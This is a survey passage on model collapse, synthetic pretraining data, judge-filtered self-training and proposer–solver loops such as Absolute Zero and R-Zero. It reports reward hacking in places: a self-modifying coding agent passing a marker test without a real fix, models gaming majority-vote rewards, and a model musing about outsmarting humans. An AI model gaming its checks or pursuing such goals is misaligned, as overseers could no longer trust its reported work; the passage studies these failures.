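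Most early experiments discarded the old data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that old text stays on the web when new text appears. They compared *replace*, in which each model trains only on the previous model's output, with *accumulate*, in which each model trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier model.

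They pretrained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. After each round, the model wrote a new dataset as large as the original, and a fresh model trained on the replaced or accumulated data. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
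| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

By round 10, the GPT-2 model's loss under replacement had reached 2.91, meaning its perplexity had risen from about 6 to 18. When the model favoured likely words more strongly while generating text, the loss reached 9.85. Accumulation prevented the damage in both cases.

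Accumulation also gives later models more training data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which each model trained on an equally large dataset written entirely by its predecessor. The GPT-2 model's loss still rose, to 2.18 in round 4, so the original stories mattered, not just the amount of text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so "real" data in this experiment means text from outside the loop, not necessarily text written by people.

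A model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules gave similar results over eight rounds. Replacement made the model much worse in the first round on synthetic data and only a little worse after that, while accumulation kept the loss roughly constant.

Images were an exception. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, on photographs of celebrities. When each model's output replaced the earlier training data, the model ended up producing essentially one face. Adding the output to the earlier data instead slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

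The accumulated-data model could still reconstruct glasses and hats when shown photographs containing them. It had kept the ability to represent these details but hardly ever produced them unprompted. Neither a reconstruction test nor a quick check of whether the faces were realistic would have revealed the loss.

### Why accumulation limits the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference using linear regression. The original dataset has T points, each with d input numbers and a label equal to a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². A model estimates the weights and uses them to generate new labels for the same inputs, again with noise. The next model learns from those labels.

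If each set of labels replaces the last, the expected error of model n on real data is

n · σ²d / (T − d − 1).

If the labels accumulate, it is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · σ²d / (T − d − 1),

which always stays below (π²/6) · σ²d / (T − d − 1).

When each round's data replaces the previous data, that round's noise adds in full to the error from earlier rounds. If the data accumulates instead, the labels from round i make up only 1/i of the data when they are added, so their noise shifts the estimate by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

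With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, the first model's error is 10/100 = 0.10. The middle column gives the error when each model trains on a dataset as large as the accumulated one but written entirely by its predecessor:

| Model | Replace | Replace, growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.164 |

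By model 100, the original data make up only 1 percent of the accumulated dataset, yet the error is just 63 percent higher than at the start. If all 11,100 points in that dataset were real, the error would be about 0.0009, roughly 180 times lower than it is. Accumulation limits the growth in error, but the extra labels add no information about the real weights.

### When a small synthetic share does harm

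That missing benefit is the subject of a much more pessimistic result. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied what happens when a dataset keeps growing but a fixed share of it is synthetic. For a large dataset of N points, they find that the error in the simplest case is approximately

σ²d/N + p²c²,

where p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic labels differ on average from the real ones. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so improvement eventually stops. Dohmatob and colleagues call this *strong model collapse* and say that a synthetic share of 1 percent can be enough to cause it.

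If σ² = 1, d = 10 and c² = 0.04, the error with 200 real points alone is about 0.05. Adding 200 synthetic points reduces it to 0.025 + 0.01 = 0.035, so the synthetic data help. With 20,000 real points the error is 0.0005, and adding 20,000 synthetic ones raises it to about 0.010, roughly 20 times higher. At a synthetic share of 1 percent, the second term is only 0.000004, which is smaller than the first term until the dataset reaches 2.5 million points. The claim about 1 percent is correct, but how much it matters depends on the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic data.

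The two regression results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the synthetic labels. Gerstgrasser and colleagues take the labels from a model fitted to the real data, so a larger original dataset makes them more accurate. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the labels' inaccuracy fixed as the dataset grows. The second assumption seems more realistic for web text written by old, weak models, whose mistakes stay online however good later models become.

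Dohmatob and colleagues also mixed stories written by a small GPT-2 model into its own training data. This slowed the improvement from training on more text. They did not see the improvement stop, but they expect it eventually would. In tests on handwritten digits, it did level off. Larger models did not reliably help. Among language models trained only on synthetic stories, larger ones did better at first, but smaller ones had lower loss beyond about 30 billion tokens.

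### Eight definitions

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. In three of them, collapse means that average error on real data rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. In a fourth, it means a change in how error falls as data increase. In the other four, it means that the output's variety shrinks towards zero, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare content disappears, or the model produces things unlike any real data.

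The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions but not another. In an earlier experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They concluded that the generator had collapsed because they counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that it had not, because the error did not keep growing. Their own regression example would also count as collapse under Alemohammad and colleagues' definition, since accumulation raises the error by up to 64 percent.

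The same problem affects the proof about normal distributions. Shumailov and colleagues showed that the variance vanishes and that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance keeps growing because the mean drifts at random, while losing the tails as the variance shrinks adds only a limited amount.

They also interpret the OPT-125m results differently. In an earlier version of that paper, perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5 to 50 percent above its starting level. This isn't collapse by several of the eight definitions, although the strange new text does fit the last one.

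Schaeffer and a co-author also worked on the accumulation study, so they are hardly neutral. But their complaint is fair, and it also applies to the mathematical case for accumulation. That case is mostly about average error, and they say nobody has worked out how the choice between replacing and accumulating data affects the other kinds of collapse. Average error can stay low while rare content disappears, as the missing glasses suggest.

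### When accumulation is enough

*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) extends the result beyond regression to models fitted by maximum likelihood. If small changes in a model's parameters cause only small changes in its output, and the data are informative about every parameter, accumulation keeps all generations close to the truth with high probability. This holds even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of samples per round must increase with the planned number of rounds, but only very slowly.

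They also constructed cases in which accumulation fails. In one, the real data lie between 0 and 1, and the first model fits them almost perfectly but gives a tiny probability, roughly 1/(4n) for n samples per round, to values between 2 and 3. Its output therefore has a fair chance of including at least one such value. The next model is built so that the best fit to a single outlier is a sharp spike, which comes with a much larger probability of outliers. The error grows from negligible to serious in a single round, even though all the real data are still in the training set.

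Barzilai and Shamir describe these cases as artificial and think that only models that behave this abruptly could fail this way. They argue that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. That may be optimistic, because large networks often have redundant parameters that the data does not determine.

Keeping the original data is not the only way to limit the error. Xu and colleagues studied loops that train only on the latest synthetic data and found that the error stays bounded if the datasets grow fast enough. When estimating the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the error after many rounds is

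1/n₀ + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …,

where nₜ is the number of samples in round t. Datasets of constant size make this sum grow forever. Doubling the size every round keeps it below 2/n₀, twice the error from the real data alone, but by round 20 the dataset is about a million times larger than the original. In general, the size has to grow faster than in proportion to the number of rounds, and faster still if the estimates are biased. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved for regression and normal distributions that collapse occurs with probability 1, and not only on average, unless the data grow fast enough or old data are kept.

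On the web, models also learn from each other. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network in which arrows show whose output each model trains on. They define collapse as a much larger error than the same amount of real data would give. Whether collapse happens depends on where each model's data come from. A reliable source can be real data or a model that was trained on real data and then left unchanged.

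In one example, a model that trains only on its own output collapses. So does a second model, which learns from both the first model and a reliable source. Two others do not collapse, including one that gets reliable data only second-hand. Access to reliable data is therefore not enough if a model also keeps learning from one that has no such access.

### Synthetic text in pretraining

Developers usually choose the style and amount of synthetic text they add to pretraining data. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), the largest controlled comparison described here, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed unfiltered web text with three kinds of text written by a 7-billion-parameter model: web pages rewritten in clear prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers,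 and new textbook chapters based on topics from the web. They measured the models' loss on English text from 15 sources.

| Synthetic text | Trained on it alone, compared with web text | Best share in a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten in clear prose | No significant gain | About 30% |
| Rewritten as questions and answers | No significant gain | About 50% at small scale, falling towards 30% |
| Textbook chapters | Notably worse | Often under 5% at small scale, then rising |

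With a large data budget, a model trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than one trained on web text alone. When the synthetic text was textbook chapters, a one-third share overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a two-thirds share did worse than no synthetic text. The best shares are approximate because Kang and colleagues tested 20 percent and 50 percent in their detailed search, but nothing in between.

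The type of text probably matters because some types contain more outside information than others. A rewritten page keeps facts and topics that its human author chose, while a chapter generated from a short outline depends much more on what the model already knows. Kang and colleagues note that the developers of Phi-4, a model trained partly on textbook-style data, credited that data with better reasoning but acknowledged a greater risk of made-up facts.

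A stronger generator didn't necessarily produce better training data. Text rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter model worked better than text rewritten by a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain, and its clear-prose rewrites were consistently worse.

The web text had the widest vocabulary, slightly wider than that of the synthetic text, and was closest to the test data, but training on it alone did not give the best results. Clearer text can evidently make up for some loss of variety. Part of the gain may have come from cleaning up unfiltered web pages, in which case developers who already filter their data carefully would benefit less.

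*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) gives a more cautious rule of thumb: successful projects typically keep synthetic data below 20 percent of the mixture and check its quality. The best share depends on the type of text and the scale of training, so neither 20 nor 30 percent is a safe limit in every case.

Kang and colleagues tested a single round, in which one model generated text and another trained on it. Their results show that synthetic text can be useful, but not that a model could keep retraining on its own output. The experiments that repeated the process give good reason not to discard the original data or reuse output without a judge to filter it, but they don't justify a general ban on synthetic data.

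The main risk is that the model loses rare content, which can easily go unnoticed in its average error. Schaeffer and colleagues expect future models to avoid a catastrophic rise in average error but still lose some rare content, often to the detriment of minority groups. They say it is unclear how much will be lost or how quickly.

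## Filtering self-generated data with a judge

A model that retrains on its unfiltered output can at best copy itself, and in practice it tends to lose rare content. If a judge filters the output first, the model trains on answers that can be much better than its usual ones, provided the judge catches the mistakes this particular model makes.

### What a judge adds

Suppose a model answers 30 percent of questions correctly, and a judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 270 of the 300 right ones and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so 79 percent of the accepted answers are right. If the model learned to match that accuracy by training on the accepted answers, it would improve from 30 to 79 percent without anyone supplying correct answers.

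Now suppose the judge has the same misconceptions as the model and accepts 90 percent of its wrong answers too. It accepts 270 right answers and 630 wrong ones, so the accepted data are still 30 percent right. The same judge might do very well on answers from people or from a different model, but only its error rate on the answers it will filter matters.

Information theory gives the same ranking. If an answer has a 30 percent chance of being right, a perfect verdict carries 0.88 bits of information about whether it is right. A verdict from the first judge carries 0.46 bits, and one from the second carries none. Sampling more answers cannot supply the missing information, because samples show only what the model tends to write.

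### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurement. Let J(f) be the average score of a model f, and let f[g] stand for f's answers after a judge g has filtered them. The generation–verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

In the example, the gap is 0.79 − 0.30 = 0.49 for the first judge and zero for the second. A relative version divides the gap by the room for improvement, which gives 0.49/0.70 = 0.70 for the first judge. A model can improve itself this way only if the gap is positive when it judges its own outputs.

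Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models before any post-training. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap or a negative one under nearly every judging method, even though they solved some problems. Under the more reliable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

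The task mattered as much as the size of the model. The table shows results in percentage points for three Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and on small sudoku puzzles with a 4×4 grid:

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

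Filtering does almost nothing for trivia, because a model that hasn't learned who wrote a book can't check a guess about it either. It would nearly triple the largest model's accuracy on sudoku, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. The smaller models couldn't take advantage of this, perhaps because their pretraining data included plenty of mathematics being checked but very little sudoku.

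The gap also closes quickly with repeated judging and retraining. On school mathematics, Song and colleagues found that it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models had become more reliable while losing some correct answers they used to find occasionally. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and filtered them out.

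Accuracy in the two smaller models rose by more than the gap predicted because they had learned to put their answers in the required format. Judged only by scores before and after training, this would have looked like self-improvement in mathematics.

When Song and colleagues used one model to judge another's outputs, a more capable judge widened the gap and a more capable generator narrowed it. A stronger model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot, so a judge that was good enough at the start may stop being useful as the model improves.

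### Sharpening

When a model judges its own answers, training adds no outside information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the resulting gains as *sharpening*. The model already gives some probability to good answers, and training makes it produce them more often. Sharpening saves computation, as AlphaZero's training did, by teaching the model to produce in one attempt what it could previously find only by generating many answers and choosing among them.

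Their simplest judge is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer. A model writes one token at a time, and choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely answer. Suppose a model begins with A 60 percent of the time and with B 40 percent. A has three equally likely continuations, and B has only one. This method produces an answer that begins with A and has a probability of 20 percent, but the answer that begins with B has a probability of 40 percent. Once the model has written both answers, it can easily compare their probabilities.

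Training towards this score raises every answer's probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three answers start at 50, 30 and 20 percent and the power is 2, the first rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 66 percent. This happens whether or not that answer is right, so sharpening helps only on questions where the model's most likely answer is a good one.

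Huang and colleagues tested seven models on reasoning tasks by drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable. This always beat drawing a single answer at random, and it often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. They then trained two models on the selected answers. Compared with choosing the most likely token at each step, training raised Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by 19 percent on competition mathematics, 12 percent on logic puzzles and 2 percent on school mathematics. Mistral-7B gained 9 percent on competition mathematics, with a wide margin of error. These figures probably overstate the gains, because Huang and colleagues chose combinations of model and task that had looked promising and reported the best version from each training run.

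In some cases, drawing more answers made the results worse. Short answers tend to have higher probabilities, so selecting by probability favoured answers that skipped the reasoning. At least one of the 50 answers was nearly always correct, so a better judge could improve the results a lot. But some tasks were true-or-false or multiple-choice, where 50 guesses would almost certainly include the right answer.

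### How good the judge has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how many errors a judge can make before filtering stops working. In their simplest case, every question has two possible answers, and a new model trains on unlimited filtered data. Let φ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and ψ the share of wrong ones. Training succeeds if the original model's error rate is below

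p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

The new model becomes perfectly accurate below this point and learns the exact opposite of the truth above it. Being below p* means that the accepted data contains more right answers than wrong ones. With φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.1, p* is 90 percent, so training would succeed in the example even though the original model is wrong 70 percent of the time. If the judge accepted 40 percent of wrong answers, p* would fall to 69 percent and training on the same model's answers would fail.

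The requirement can be looser when there are more than two possible answers, because wrong answers need not all be the same. Feng and colleagues trained a transformer to compute the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. Its answers were within 1 percent of the truth for 20 percent of matrices. At least one of its 50 most probable answers was that accurate for 60 percent of matrices, but it ranked such an answer first for only 19 percent.

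They then trained new models from scratch on up to 10 million of the original model's answers. Without a judge, the new models did worse than the original. With a perfect judge, their accuracy was nearly double the original's. The break-even point was a p* of about 0.65, equivalent to a judge that accepts every right answer and 54 percent of the wrong ones. Only about a third of the answers accepted at that point were right, so even a weak judge can be useful if the errors it lets through are scattered.

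A more capable model is not always a better judge. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues used Llama 2 to write news summaries and tried three ways of selecting the best. When they selected by similarity to human-written summaries, training on the top eighth of Llama 2's summaries beat training on the full set of human ones. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but selecting with it worked about as well as selecting at random, and worse than selecting with Llama 2 itself. Feng and colleagues point out that Llama 2 was choosing from news articles it had not trained on, so the articles added some new information.

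### Drifting towards the judge's opinion

Repeating the cycle makes the judge's errors more important. Return to the first judge, but suppose that 5 percent of the model's answers come from a misconception that the judge shares and accepts 90 percent of the time. It still accepts only 10 percent of the other wrong answers. If each new model exactly copies the accepted data, the shares change as follows:

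| Round | Right | Shared misconception | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| 1 | 71% | 12% | 17% |
| 2 | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Limit | 86% | 14% | 0% |

Overall accuracy improves in every round, but the misconception becomes nearly three times as common. By the end, the misconception accounts for all the remaining errors, and the judge approves of the model's right and wrong answers equally.

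*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proved a result of this kind for linear regression. The judge has its own estimate of the true weights and accepts any data point close enough to that estimate. In the first rounds, filtering removes random errors and usually helps. But each round also moves the model closer to the judge's estimate, and with enough data per round the model eventually matches it exactly. The model therefore reaches the true weights if the judge is unbiased, but if the judge is slightly biased, the model improves for a while and then stalls or gets worse. A stricter judge speeds this up but doesn't change the weights the model ends up with.

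A model that draws handwritten digits behaved similarly. It started with only 500 real images and retrained for 40 rounds on the 10 percent of its drawings that a judge rated most realistic. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the best version scored 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on 60,000 real images. The strongest judge had trained on those same 60,000 images, so the model was learning about them indirectly through the judge's ratings. With judges trained on fewer images, the model stopped improving early or began to get worse.

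A judge can also remove good data that is rare. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a hospital that filters synthetic patient records by comparing them with its own patients. The filter discards unusual records because they look wrong. For normal distributions, they proved that if the judge always favors samples near one target, variety shrinks to zero even when the training set keeps all earlier data. Without a filter, keeping the earlier data prevents this kind of collapse, so here the judge makes things worse. A single target is an extreme assumption, but any judge based on only part of the real data will tend to favor samples that resemble that part. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of variety by letting several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging their records.

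Even a judge that measures every error exactly can be too strict. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) show that when the model's answers vary little, a strict judge mostly accepts answers to questions the model already handles well, so the accepted data are accurate but the model learns little from them. Some extra randomness can help, because a few answers will then be better than the model's usual attempt. In their regression setting, stricter filtering could also increase the final error when training updated only some of the model's parameters, partly because it left fewer examples.

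### Exact checkers

The most independent judges apply rules that training cannot change. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) pairs a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by logical rules. Feng and colleagues cite this as an example of a natural judge. To make training data, the developers generated random diagrams, had the program deduce what followed, and traced each fact back to the steps that proved it. This gave them about 100 million theorems with machine-generated proofs that were correct by construction.

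The language model learned from these examples to suggest extra points and lines, the one step the rules could not supply. Each time the model added a construction to a new problem, the program tried again to complete the proof. A bad suggestion wasted time but could not produce a false proof. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 10 for the best earlier program.

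AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, extended the approach to other areas of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A language model translated informal problems into millions of Lean statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, learning from the proofs that passed Lean's checks. At the 2024 Olympiad it solved three of the six problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, and their combined score reached the silver-medal standard. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days of computing.

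AlphaProof's training loop closely resembles AlphaZero's, with Lean in place of the rules of the game. More training cannot make Lean accept an invalid step, so the drift that Yi and colleagues describe does not apply to the validity of AlphaProof's proofs.

### Learned judges

Most mathematics is written in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Checking only the final answer rewards lucky guesses and doesn't work for problems that ask for a proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a judge model trained to find faults in proofs. A second check looks for faults that the judge has made up. The model that writes the proofs learns to find and fix problems in its own work before submitting it.

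As the proofs improved, judging them became harder. The developers used more computation to check each difficult proof, then trained the judge further on the verdicts, without human labels. The system performed well in competition mathematics, which is good evidence that a learned judge can support training on problems that don't have short answers.

Checking an answer repeatedly removes only the errors that differ between checks. If three judges each make independent mistakes 10 percent of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If all three overlook the same invalid step, the vote is no better than one judge. Asking the judge in different ways can help a little. Song and colleagues found that three ways of questioning the same 72-billion-parameter model each gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.7 when an answer had to pass all three. They also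 found that when models scored their own answers out of 10, the most common score was 10.

Judges do worse still when a poor answer looks impressive. Yu and colleagues found that when length, formatting or tone favoured the worse of two answers, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better one only 36 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. With a written list of criteria, it scored 75 percent. Its worst result was 28 percent, on formatting, and GPT-4o mini scored 24 percent on length. Two models built to judge answers averaged 43 and 47 percent without criteria and 65 percent with them, below most of the general-purpose models.

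These pairs were chosen to mislead, and there were only 50 for each trick, so the figures are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary answers. But training can make such cases common. A model that earns a higher score for longer answers will write longer answers, so more and more of its output will be the kind its judge gets wrong.

### Majority votes

The least independent judge is the model's own most common answer, found by a vote among many samples. Voting works well when errors are scattered. If the right answer comes up 30 percent of the time and 70 different wrong answers come up 1 percent of the time each, the right answer will nearly always win. But if one wrong answer comes up 40 percent of the time, that answer will usually win.

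Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and earned a reward for each one that agreed with the most common answer. On separate competition problems, its accuracy peaked at about double its level before training. With two of the three training sets, that peak matched the best results of training on the correct answers.

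On the third and hardest set, about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. All 32 solutions therefore agreed, which earned the maximum reward. The same thing happened on an easier set when training ran longer.

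*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether or not it is right. A model can even learn to give an answer that doesn't depend on the question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a smaller Qwen model training on science problems learned to give 0 as its final answer. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that 68.4 grams were needed, answered 0, and received full reward. A test of its final answers would have suggested that it couldn't solve the problem.

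Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to limit the damage. Stopping training at the right time preserved most of the gains, and known answers for 1 percent of the problems were enough to choose when to stop. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. Using the original model's votes throughout, instead of updating them, kept training stable and worked about as well. A frozen judge like this can still be wrong, but its votes don't shift as the model's answers change.

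According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unclear when voting can replace real verification. The paper points to studies in which gains came from rewards unrelated to correctness, or from test problems the model had already seen in pretraining. Some of the early success attributed to voting may therefore have come mostly from other causes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent that can rewrite its own program may find a way around even a simple automatic test. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly modifies itself, keeps an archive of the resulting agents and branches from them, so it can explore many lines of development at once (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026).

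In one experiment in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the agent had to fix a fault in itself. Its underlying language model sometimes wrote fake records of using software tools. To detect this, the developers inserted special markers whenever a tool ran. If the model's own text contained those markers, the model was imitating a tool record. An agent could score up to 1 point for avoiding fake records and, once it had none, another point for using tools every time.

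One version of the agent scored highly without solving the problem. Another scored 1.67 out of 2 and made some real progress, so the score alone could not distinguish a real repair from a false one. A test that searches for markers will pass any record that lacks them, whatever the reason they are missing. The developers had hidden the checking code from the agent while it was modifying itself, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

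### What an exact checker leaves open

Tests of programs have a similar weakness when they leave out part of the task. Suppose a program has to sort a list, and the checker confirms only that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list will pass. The checker applies its specification correctly, but the specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

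Formal mathematics has the same problem. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so a careless translation can turn a false claim into a true one. If a translator accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them. Lean can check that the proof is valid but not that the translation is faithful, because it has no access to the original problem. Mistranslations matter a great deal to someone who wants to rely on the result, which is why people translated AlphaProof's contest problems by hand. They matter less for training, since a proof of the wrong statement is still a correct proof to learn from.

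A checker also doesn't control which problems it receives. It keeps accepting easy proofs however many it has already seen, so a model can score almost perfectly while learning nothing new. When Yu and colleagues had language models invent 1,000 tasks each without examples, the most varied set contained the equivalent of only 12 distinct kinds of task. With a collection of 175 existing tasks to draw on, the best of four methods raised this to 29. They warn that models writing problems without guidance tend to favour tidy, familiar ones and neglect rare and difficult ones.

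## Repeated self-training of language models

A language model that writes its own training problems needs a reliable judge, and the problems have to stay difficult, varied and answerable as the model improves. Proposer–solver systems try to ensure this by rewarding the proposer for problems at the edge of the solver's ability. These systems often work well for a few rounds, then stop improving or get worse.

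### Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues built Absolute Zero around short Python programs. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. In *deduction* tasks, the model predicts the output. In *abduction* tasks, it looks for an input that produces a given output. In *induction* tasks, it writes a program to fit some examples, and Python tests the program on others that the model has not seen.

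The same model proposes and solves the tasks:

1. The model reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the proposed program twice and rejects it if it crashes, gives inconsistent outputs or uses a banned package.
3. The model tries to solve the task several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. Training updates the model using its rewards for both proposing and solving.

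A correct answer earns the solver 1 point. If the solver's success rate is r, the proposer earns 1 − r, or nothing if r is 0 or 1. With eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875 for a task the solver gets right once and 0.125 for one it gets right seven times. Badly formatted or invalid responses lose points in either role. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example at the start, a function that returns its input unchanged.

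Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on coding and mathematics tests from 39.8 to 46.8 percent. The version specialised in code rose from 40.2 to 50.4 percent, with most of the gain in mathematics, although every training task was about code. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored lower, at 48.6 percent, but it had started from the general version of Qwen. From that starting point, the human-written problems worked slightly better (48.6 against 46.8 percent).

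Larger models gained more. The code-specialised versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Training the proposer mattered surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the general 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.4 points lower than when they trained both. It scored 3.5 points lower when they used only deduction tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also saw some worrying reasoning when they trained Llama-3.1-8B. The model once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need human oversight. Isolated passages are weak evidence that a model has a stable goal, but the training did not penalize them because Python checked only the model's answers.

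### R-Zero

Many questions have no program to check the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used majority votes instead. It trained two copies of a language model in turn, one to propose mathematics questions and one to solve them.

The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer earns

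1 − 2|p − 1/2|,

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The formula gives 1 if five answers match, 0.6 if seven match and 0 if all ten do. The updated proposer then writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those with three to seven matching answers and trains the solver to give the majority answer.

Here p measures agreement among the solver's answers, not their correctness. A question such as "Will a tossed coin land heads or tails?" could split the answers evenly and earn the full reward. Even among sensible questions, the proposer learns to produce those on which the solver's vote is least decisive, and that vote is then used as the training label.

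R-Zero still produced good results at first. In three rounds, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9 percent, compared with about 50.6 percent from training on human-labelled problems. On three tests of general reasoning, the average rose from 26.3 to 31.2 percent, a smaller gain than the 7.5 points reported in the paper's abstract. With an untrained proposer, the mathematics average rose by only 2.4 points, so training the proposer mattered more than it did in Absolute Zero.

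Meanwhile, the labels got worse. With GPT-4o's answers as the reference, 79 percent of labels were right in the first round, 69 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third. With Gemini as the reference, accuracy was lower still. The table shows those figures alongside a variant in which a single model played both roles:

| Round | Two models: mathematics score | Two models: correct labels | One model: mathematics score | One model: correct labels |
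|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

Huang and colleagues suspect that the single model was overconfident about its own questions. Using two models delayed the decline by two rounds but did not prevent it.

### After more rounds

Larger models kept improving for longer. In R-Zero, the 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round, while the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three. Both are tiny by current standards, so these experiments can't show how long a frontier model would keep improving.

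In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked at 43.0 percent in round 4 and ended at 28.9 percent. They say the decline began in round 9, but in their test of saved models, accuracy had already fallen to 38.3 percent by round 8.

They also tracked four common warning signs: the variance of the rewards, the entropy of the model's choices and two measures of variety in its wording. All four fluctuated without giving any warning. But between rounds 4 and 15, the average number of different correct solution methods among eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. The model could therefore vary its wording while using fewer solution methods.

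Wang and colleagues proposed another measure, *learnable information gain*, which estimates how much new material each round contains. After each round, they train a small language model on the questions and answers from that round. They then measure how well it predicts the next round's text. If ℓ(D) is the small model's average loss per token on dataset D, the gain in round t is

C(t) = ℓ(D(t)) − ℓ(D(t−1)),

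where the small model has trained on D(t−1). If that model matched the old data's distribution exactly, the gain would equal

D(Pₜ‖Pₜ₋₁) + H(Pₜ) − H(Pₜ₋₁),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy.

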